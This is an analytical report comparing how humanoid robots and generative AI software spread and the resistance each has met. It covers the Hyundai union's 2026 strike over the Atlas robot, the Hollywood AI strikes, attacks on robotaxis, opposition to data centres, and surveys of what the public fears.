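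Musk's account of the difficulties is more useful than his dates. On an earlier call with investors, he said Optimus would be the hardest product to scale up that Tesla had ever made, because every part is new. An electric carmaker can buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but nobody supplies parts for humanoids in bulk. Tesla also lacks training data for robots, whereas millions of its cars record how people drive. Musk therefore wants 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practising in an "Optimus Academy", according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026), so Tesla's early output would displace nobody. His record on dates is poor. In January 2025 he forecast roughly 10,000 robots that year, and a year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, as Electrek reported.

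Hyundai, which controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, would start work at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia in 2028, at first putting parts in order for the assembly line. Hyundai also said the company would be able to build 30,000 robots a year by then. Boston Dynamics has since shelved a stock market listing, and Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of similar listings by humanoid makers (Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026)).

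Agility went public in November 2026. According to Alexander, it reports more than $300 million in firm orders over several years from customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. That would buy about 10,000 humanoids at the average price, but the average reflects many small Chinese models, and Agility's customers pay for much more than the machine. Employers pay about $500,000 for a trial of Digit alone, nearly 17 times the price of an average humanoid. These added costs help explain why robots of all kinds are still cost-competitive for so few tasks, even though a humanoid can cost less than a year's wages.

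### What forecasters expect

In an Oxford lecture in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that two-legged robots would "begin to do useful work" alongside human tradespeople by April 2028. He had been more doubtful a year earlier, when an Amazon research paper about a purpose-built system for stowing warehouse stock persuaded him that the best automation came from specialised hardware and a few carefully chosen tasks. He said then that he would have to admit he was wrong if two-legged robots arrived together with generally capable AI.

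Brooks predicts that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. Jack Clark's forecast is compatible with this, because a few robots carrying materials for electricians in 2028 would satisfy it, while Brooks is talking about products that any employer can buy. The two do disagree about how far improvements in AI can make up for poor hardware. Both have money at stake, since Clark's company, Anthropic, sells AI and Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

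Market analysts are just as divided. Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains through 2028. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis does not expect large-scale commercial take-off until after 2032, and forecasts more than 700,000 humanoids a year for real-world work by 2035. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast total shipments of 510,000 a year by 2030. By September, IDC had raised that to more than 750,000, and a forecast that changes so much in five months is a weak basis for planning.

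### How long until robots equal 1% of American jobs?

About 160 million people work in the United States, so 1% is 1.6 million jobs. The number of robots needed to do that much work depends on how long each one runs and how much it gets done:

robots needed = 1.6 million × 40 ÷ (hours the robot works per week × its output per hour compared with a person's)

A robot that works 40 hours a week at a person's pace replaces one full-time worker, so the country would need 1.6 million of them. If each robot kept that pace for 120 hours a week, 533,000 would be enough. A robot that works at half a person's speed and is down for repairs a fifth of the time produces 40% of a person's hourly output, so on a 40-hour week the country would need four million.

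IDC counted 25,000 robots shipped in half a year. At that rate, about 50,000 would ship in 2026, close to Counterpoint's forecast. If shipments then double every year, the total shipped since the start of 2026 reaches 150,000 in 2027, 350,000 in 2028, 750,000 in 2029 and 1.55 million in 2030, and passes 1.6 million early in 2031. If they quadruple every year, the total passes 1.6 million in 2029.

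That assumes every humanoid in the world goes to the United States, which is false. DW reports that the American communications regulator has banned foreign-made humanoids, and nearly all humanoids are Chinese. Makers outside China shipped only about 5% of the total, or about 2,500 a year. The last two columns of the table assume that American employers get all of those robots and no others. Each entry is the year the total would become large enough.

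| What each robot can do | Robots needed | World supply, doubling | World supply, quadrupling | Non-Chinese supply, doubling | Non-Chinese supply, quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours a week, a person's output | 533,000 | 2029 | 2028 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 120 hours a week, 0.4 of a person's output | 1.33 million | 2030 | 2029 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 40 hours a week, a person's output | 1.6 million | 2031 | 2029 | 2035 | 2031 |
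| 40 hours a week, 0.4 of a person's output | 4 million | 2032 | 2029 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hours and reliability change the number of robots more than sevenfold, but they move the date by three years at most, because yearly doubling multiplies the number of robots by eight in three years. The highest count of humanoids shipped in 2026 is about twice the lowest, so that disagreement moves the date by only about a year. The growth rate and the source of supply affect the date much more.

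Humanoid shipments have recently more than quadrupled each year, but IDC's forecast for 2030 implies that they will roughly double each year from now on. Growth could also slow much sooner. If American employers bought humanoids only as fast as they now install industrial robots, they would need more than 40 years to reach 1.6 million, even if none wore out. But one successful factory could make the table's estimates far too cautious. At Musk's figure of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla alone would build 1.6 million in 80 weeks.

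Whether a robot saves labour also depends on its reliability. Agility says Digit moved about 25,000 crates at the sites of the German parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy. If moving a crate by hand takes one minute and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure, a 98% reliable robot saves 50 minutes of work for every 50 crates but adds five minutes of sorting out failures. At 90% reliability, it adds 25 minutes, which is half the time saved. If the failures also stop other machines, the robot may do more harm than good.

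Robots equal to 1% of jobs would mean ten for every thousand workers, ten times as many as American industry added between 1993 and 2007. Even that smaller number hurt the towns that received the robots. A national total well below 1% could therefore cause serious local losses if most of the machines went to a few warehouse districts.

### How fast generative AI has spread

Generative AI is already used at work far more widely than any robot. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites recent research by Bick and colleagues, which found that generative AI spread through workplaces faster than personal computers had. Their earlier surveys found that by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, and 23% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week.

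These figures do not refute Brooks's claim that software takes 20 years to spread, because they count people who try a program, not firms that reorganise around it. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as an adopter of generative AI, but nobody has lost a task. Even the use of language models falls well short of what they could do, as records of Claude's use in computing jobs show. The gap is much wider for robots, which are cost-competitive for very few of the tasks they can do.

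Software could also help robots spread faster. OpenAI has merged its robotics team into its main research group because its general models have begun to control robots directly, according to Alexander, and it plans to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027. Once one machine has learned a task, its maker can copy the skill to every identical machine overnight. Thousands of humanoids that now dance at exhibitions or practise in data centres might then suddenly become useful, if their hands were good enough. After that, the number of robots would limit how much work they could do.

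### Why the speed of a shock matters

Levy Yeyati argues that even if robots and software eventually displaced the same number of people, the speed of displacement would matter a great deal, because displaced workers need instructors, course places, qualifications and time, and no country can expand the supply of these instantly.

His model holds the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only the speed. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and fastest at the halfway point, where the yearly loss of jobs reaches its peak:

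peak share of workers displaced per year = eventual share of work automated × speed of adoption ÷ 4

On the slower of his two paths, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. The speed is 0.3 and displacement peaks at 2.625% of the workforce per year, which implies that machines eventually take over 35% of work. On the faster path, the same change takes 4.4 years, the speed is about 1, and displacement peaks at about 8.75% per year. In a workforce of 160 million, the worst year would displace roughly 4 million people on the slower path and 14 million on the faster one.

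The retraining system in the model can handle at most 2.625% of the workforce a year, which is the slower path's peak. On the faster path a long queue forms, and those who finish retraining enter their new occupations together, which pushes down wages there. The longer wait and lower wages make retraining less worthwhile, so more people give up and live on disability insurance or an early pension, as many middle-aged and older Americans did after factory robots arrived. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%.

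These losses offset part of the gain from automating sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is worth it only if the remaining automation would raise labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or 12% if the free time of people who stop working is not counted as a benefit. Each extra person displaced at the peak of the slower path also lengthens the wait for everyone else in the queue, costing them a combined 1.29 years of average earnings. Employers do not pay that cost when they automate, so they may automate sooner than is good for the economy.

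These results come from a simulation, not from observing such a shock. The 8% matches data on displaced workers, but the 26% depends on how quickly training can expand and on the assumption that 35% of work disappears. In the model, displaced people move into a separate group of jobs that does not grow with the new technology, but a boom in new kinds of work would shorten the queue. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. It fits what happened to American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared almost at once, and to German car workers, who had years to move to other tasks.

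The calculation is the same for robots and software, so software, which is spreading faster, should do more harm per displaced worker. But workers displaced by either would join the same queue for training. A packer who lost a job to a robot while millions of clerks were looking for training would wait behind them. The cost that one more displaced worker imposes on the others falls from 1.29 years of earnings at the peak to 0.46 five years later, partly because the model gives less weight to later losses. By that measure, robots would do least damage if they arrived well after software's worst years.

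## Which has met more resistance so far, robots or software AI?

Software AI has faced longer strikes than robots have, and more people in rich Western countries name it as a threat. People have physically attacked robots more often than anything connected with software, but few of the attackers seem to have lost work to a robot. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of millions of people have used AI software, while very few have worked beside a humanoid. The largest industrial dispute involving humanoids, at Hyundai in South Korea, concerned a robot that had not yet reached the workers' factories.

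### The Hyundai dispute

After Hyundai announced its plans for the Atlas humanoid in January 2026, the union at its South Korean plants insisted that no robot with new technology could enter production without an agreement between management and labour. According to Huxiu's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), the union wanted the right to negotiate before robots arrived, and guarantees about jobs, pay and transfers, rather than a permanent ban. West Coast dockworkers struck a similar bargain in 1960.

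Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the union added a demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" when annual pay talks opened in May. Most of its other demands were familiar, including 149,600 won (about $110) more in monthly base pay, a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60.

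The talks stalled, and on 24 June the union held a strike vote. Of its 39,668 members, 37,348 voted and 34,371 backed a strike (양, 2026, *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*). That is 92% of those who voted and 87% of all members. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) mistakenly gives 92% as the share of all members. Members were voting on the whole list of demands, so the result does not show that 92% wanted to strike over robots.

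The strikes began on 13 July, with each shift stopping work two hours early for three days. They continued in short stretches until 21 August, when the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Some reports put the total at 60 hours, which is how long each worker struck, and others at 120, which is how much time the production lines lost across two shifts.

Estimates of lost sales also differ. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry sources who put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won, or roughly $1.7 billion. On the same day, Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, put it at more than 1 trillion won. The higher figure fits the number of vehicles better, because it implies about 42 million won ($30,000) per vehicle, a plausible price for a new car, while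 1 trillion won implies about 18 million won ($13,000). Huxiu's rough estimate for the first three days, about 5,000 vehicles and over 200 billion won, also implies about 40 million won per vehicle. These figures are for lost sales, not lost profits, and Hyundai could make up some of the production later in the year.

### What the workers settled for

Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August. Monthly base pay rose by 100,000 won ($74), and workers received a bonus of four months' base pay plus 12.7 million won and 15 company shares. Hyundai will raise the retirement age if the law changes. It will also hire 500 technical workers for its Korean production lines, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026).

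The union won much less on robots than it had asked for. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects, and the two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Neither promise gives the union a veto over Atlas. Management also got a joint statement that physical AI and robotics are essential to the industry's future.

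Some Korean journalists saw Hyundai's hiring of 500 production workers as the real concession on automation. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe a compromise in which the workers accepted the move to new kinds of factory in return for greater job security. But Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which is openly hostile to the union's leaders. The 500 hires would restore about one in twenty of those jobs.

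Members approved the deal on 31 August without much enthusiasm. Of the 31,166 who voted, 19,183 (61.55%) were in favour. Counting the 8,472 who abstained, 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, calculates that 48.4% of all members supported it. Nobody has shown why 11,914 members voted against the deal, and they may have included both people who wanted a veto over robots and people who wanted a bigger bonus.

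### How far did robots cause the strike?

News reports in July disagreed about whether Hyundai workers were striking over robots. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, presented the stoppage as a strike against Atlas. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, reported that Hyundai denied this. The company said that the talks did not cover the possible use of robots in South Korea and that the union's demands concerned pay, bonuses and retirement.

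Hyundai's denial went too far. The union's demands included job guarantees related to AI, and the final deal covered new technology. Some of the pay claims were also related to robots. The union wanted fixed monthly salaries for some workers, whose pay depends on their hours, because it feared that robots would reduce overtime even if nobody lost a job.

But pay and retirement were the main causes of the 2026 strikes. 최 and Herald Economy both list pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers among the issues that divided the two sides, and neither lists robots. The same union had struck for 16 hours in 2025, before Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas. In 2026 it ended the strikes once Hyundai offered more money, although it had won only information and discussion about robots. It would probably have gone on strike even without Atlas, perhaps for less time.

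Fear of automation was also hard to separate from fear of foreign competition. Hyundai's factory in Georgia opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, roughly one robot for every two people, compared with one for every seven in a typical car plant. Hyundai plans to raise the factory's capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028, and Huxiu reports that the Korean union feared this expansion would draw production, investment and hiring away from South Korea. A worker in Ulsan, Hyundai's main Korean manufacturing city, could lose work both to an American factory and to its robots.

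The Hyundai dispute gives only modest support to the idea that a humanoid body provokes people. The workers had long shared their factories with robot arms, yet a humanoid became the focus of their campaign for a say over new technology. But they had not worked beside it, so their objection was to what it might do to their jobs rather than how it felt to be near it. They were also well placed to object, with a large union and the power to halt production at the country's biggest carmaker. Most packers and cleaners whom robots might displace have neither.

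### Who attacks robots in public?

Attacks on robots in the street have usually come from people whose jobs were not at risk. HitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada in 2014, took nobody's job. Someone destroyed it two weeks into its American trip, but its creators never publicly identified the attacker, so the incident is poor evidence of a backlash against automation.

Some of the attackers are children. *Why do children abuse robots?* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 23 children who had mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Most thought of the robot as humanlike but mistreated it because they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed doing so. Human features evidently don't protect a robot from abuse, and the abuse need not come from fear or resentment.

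Driverless taxis have been more frequent targets, for several reasons. In Chandler, Arizona, people threw rocks at Waymo's test vans and slashed their tyres, and one man pointed a gun at a van. In December 2018, The New York Times reported nearly two dozen such incidents over two years. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in neighbouring Tempe in March 2018, and several residents who objected said they did not want companies to test dangerous machines on their streets.

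In 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They objected to safety failures, surveillance and the dominance of cars in the city, and many of them would have been just as unhappy with human drivers. The following February, a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire with a firework. No organised campaign was behind the attack, which looks more like the vandalism that sometimes follows a sports victory than a protest about work.

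Policing played a larger part in Los Angeles in June 2025, when people burned several Waymos during protests against immigration raids. The cars carry cameras, and police had used their footage in an investigation. They were also expensive, belonged to a large technology company and had no driver who might get hurt. Any of these features could have made them a target, and it is unclear from the fires alone which mattered most.

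Other robots have drawn similar anger. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco used a security robot to patrol the pavements around its building, where homeless people had been camping. The charity said people knocked the robot over, covered it with a tarpaulin and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. They apparently resented it for moving poor people along, and might have resented a human guard for the same reason.

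Delivery robots cause more everyday irritation. In Chicago in late 2025, thousands of people signed a petition to pause their use, mainly because of safety and access on the pavements. In Los Angeles, the robot company Serve gave police video that helped convict two men who had tried to steal one of its robots, though the attempted theft is weak evidence of what the men thought about automation.

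People whose jobs are at risk from driverless vehicles have mostly turned to petitions and legislation. In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan, China, petitioned the authorities to limit the city's robotaxis because its drivers were losing income. The Teamsters, the American union that represents many truck drivers, backed two California bills to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed one in 2023 and the other in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. These campaigns were directly about jobs, but they attracted less attention than the burning of driverless cars.

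The available cases are a poor guide to how common each motive is, because a burning taxi is far more likely to make national news than a warehouse worker quietly jamming a robot. Attackers may also have several motives at once. For example, someone who hates a technology company's power may also fear for a relative's job. Still, Hiebert's claim that the burning of Waymos is an early sign of a revolt against robots needs evidence about motives that these incidents do not provide.

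People have burned Waymo's cars even though the cars have no faces, which also fits poorly with Clark's theory. Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026) describes turned heads and raised eyebrows as a humanoid walked down a crowded Fifth Avenue in New York on 3 December 2026. This is close to the street scene that Altman imagined, but people could easily take one robot on one afternoon for a publicity stunt. A proper test of the prediction would need many robots doing work that New Yorkers do for a living.

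### Strikes against software

The best-known strikes involving software AI took place in Hollywood in 2023. About 11,500 film and television writers struck for 148 days, and the actors' union, with about 160,000 members, struck for 118 days. As at Hyundai, machines were not the only issue. Both unions also wanted higher pay and a larger share of streaming income, and the writers wanted minimum staffing on television shows.

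The writers nevertheless held out for limits on the use of AI in scripts. They rejected the studios' first offer of annual meetings to discuss advances in technology, though Hyundai's workers accepted a similar offer three years later. The writers' final contract stopped studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI, and 99% of those who voted approved it. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of their faces and voices.

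AI was the central issue in a later strike by video-game performers, who provide characters' voices and movements. The strike lasted from July 2024 until June 2025. The performers wanted protection against companies using AI to copy them without consent. The games companies said the two sides had already agreed on 24 of 25 proposals, leaving protection against AI as the obstacle.

| Dispute | Workers | Length | What they won on machines |
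|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, 2026 | About 39,700 | 60 hours each | Information, discussions and 500 hires |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 11,500 | 148 days | Limits on AI in writing |
| Hollywood actors, 2023 | 160,000 | 118 days | Consent and pay for digital copies |
| Video-game performers, 2024–25 | About 2,500 | Nearly 11 months | Consent and disclosure for digital copies |

The lengths of these strikes are not strictly comparable. A car company loses thousands of vehicles when a plant stops for a few hours, while studios can keep releasing finished films for months, so performers and writers have to stay out longer to exert the same pressure. Many actors were also not working when their strike began. But the video-game dispute is a clearer case of workers striking over a machine than Hyundai's, and that machine was software. The performers feared losing control of their own voices and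 movements, a threat an accounts clerk would not face.

Individual resistance at work is harder to measure. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, including 41% of younger employees. The survey counted refusing to use AI tools as sabotage, so these figures may include people who only avoided the tools, which is not comparable to frame-breaking. Writer also had a commercial interest in the results, since it advises companies on getting their staff to adopt AI.

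Workers can refuse software more easily than a robot on an assembly line. An office worker can leave a program closed and do the task the old way, often without a manager noticing, but a welder cannot ignore a robot arm on the line. Software may therefore meet much resistance that never becomes a public dispute.

### Does software need a physical target?

Opponents of AI software have also found visible targets, above all the data centres that run it. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. About $18 billion of the first total was blocked and the rest delayed, though some of the delayed projects might have run late anyway.

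No campaign against robots has stopped anywhere near as much investment as opposition to data centres has. That opposition has also spread to elections. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices in Georgia, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major issue.

Local opposition to data centres may have little to do with the AI software they run. The objections that Data Center Watch recorded were mainly about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Residents could raise most of these against a data centre that served only video streaming, or against a large factory, and someone who objects to the noise may use a chatbot every day.

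Data centres are also easier to block than chatbots or robotaxis. A developer usually needs local permission to build, so opponents can attend public hearings and vote out councillors. People who dislike AI for other reasons, including its effect on jobs, can join a campaign that began over water or electricity, and they may make it larger and angrier than a fight over an ordinary warehouse. It is unclear how much they add, because the same project usually raises all of these issues together.

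The Hollywood strikes show that workers who already have an organisation don't need a physical target to resist software AI. The writers could strike against known employers and bargain over how those employers used the software. Freelance translators have no such employer or union, so a building or a well-known company might matter more to them as a target for their anger.

A few people have attacked the homes of those who back AI or its data centres. In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors say the 20-year-old they charged had written about the danger of AI destroying humanity. Days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". These attacks could have killed people, whereas burning an empty robotaxi destroys property.

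Two attacks are too few to show a trend, and fear of extinction is a different grievance from losing a job. But the attacks are evidence that software can provoke people despite being abstract. When no machine is within reach, people can direct their anger at an executive or a politician, as the Wiltshire cloth workers did at their employers. A chief executive who is famous for a product may attract more anger than the little-known maker of a warehouse robot.

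### Which do people say they fear more?

In its Tech Compass survey for 2025, the German engineering company Bosch asked adults in seven countries which technologies they feared for their effect on society. Overall, 34% named AI and 30% named humanoid and service robots, according to Narayan (2025), in *AI or humanoid robots?*. A year earlier the figures were 38% and 30%, so the narrower gap reflects a fall in the share naming AI.

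The average conceals a sharp difference between countries.

| Country | AI | Humanoid and service robots |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 46% | 31% |
| Germany | 43% | 19% |
| France | 42% | 28% |
| United States | 40% | 28% |
| Brazil | 37% | 44% |
| India | 22% | 28% |

Narayan attributes the German figures to Denmark, which was not among the countries surveyed. Narayan gives no separate figures for China, but if the overall results are simple averages of the seven countries, roughly one in ten Chinese respondents named AI and one in three named robots, which would put China with Brazil and India.

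In the four Western countries, AI was the greater worry by 12 to 24 points, while elsewhere people seem to have worried more about robots. This may be because desk work makes up more of the economy in the Western countries, and people tend to fear the technology that threatens their own kind of job. But the question was about society rather than work, so respondents may have been thinking of false information, surveillance or war. India's low figures for both technologies also suggest a general optimism about new technology that has little to do with jobs.

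The total for robots depends on what counts as a robot. Self-driving cars, named by 19% of respondents, and industrial robots, named by 16%, are also robots in the broad sense. The percentages for all the technologies add up to 154, so respondents could choose more than one, and the three robot figures can't simply be added together. The share who named at least one kind of robot could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. AI was the more common fear if the share was near the lower end of that range, but robots were the more common fear over most of it.

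In an older American survey, *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), the Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults thought widespread use of driverless cars would be a bad idea for society and 26% a good one. Opinion was more favourable towards two uses of software: 27% thought police use of facial recognition would be a bad idea, and 31% said the same of social media companies using algorithms to find false information. Driverless cars, the only robots of the three, were the least popular, but they can kill their passengers, so the answers partly reflect concern about road safety.

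Pew ran its survey in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and Americans may have become warier of software since then. Bosch published its results in January 2025, before humanoids began to ship in the tens of thousands, and people everywhere have seen far more of them since. Bosch's survey is easy to repeat, and repeating it would be most informative in countries such as China, where humanoids are most common. If fear of robots rises faster there than fear of AI, familiarity has not made people more comfortable with robots.
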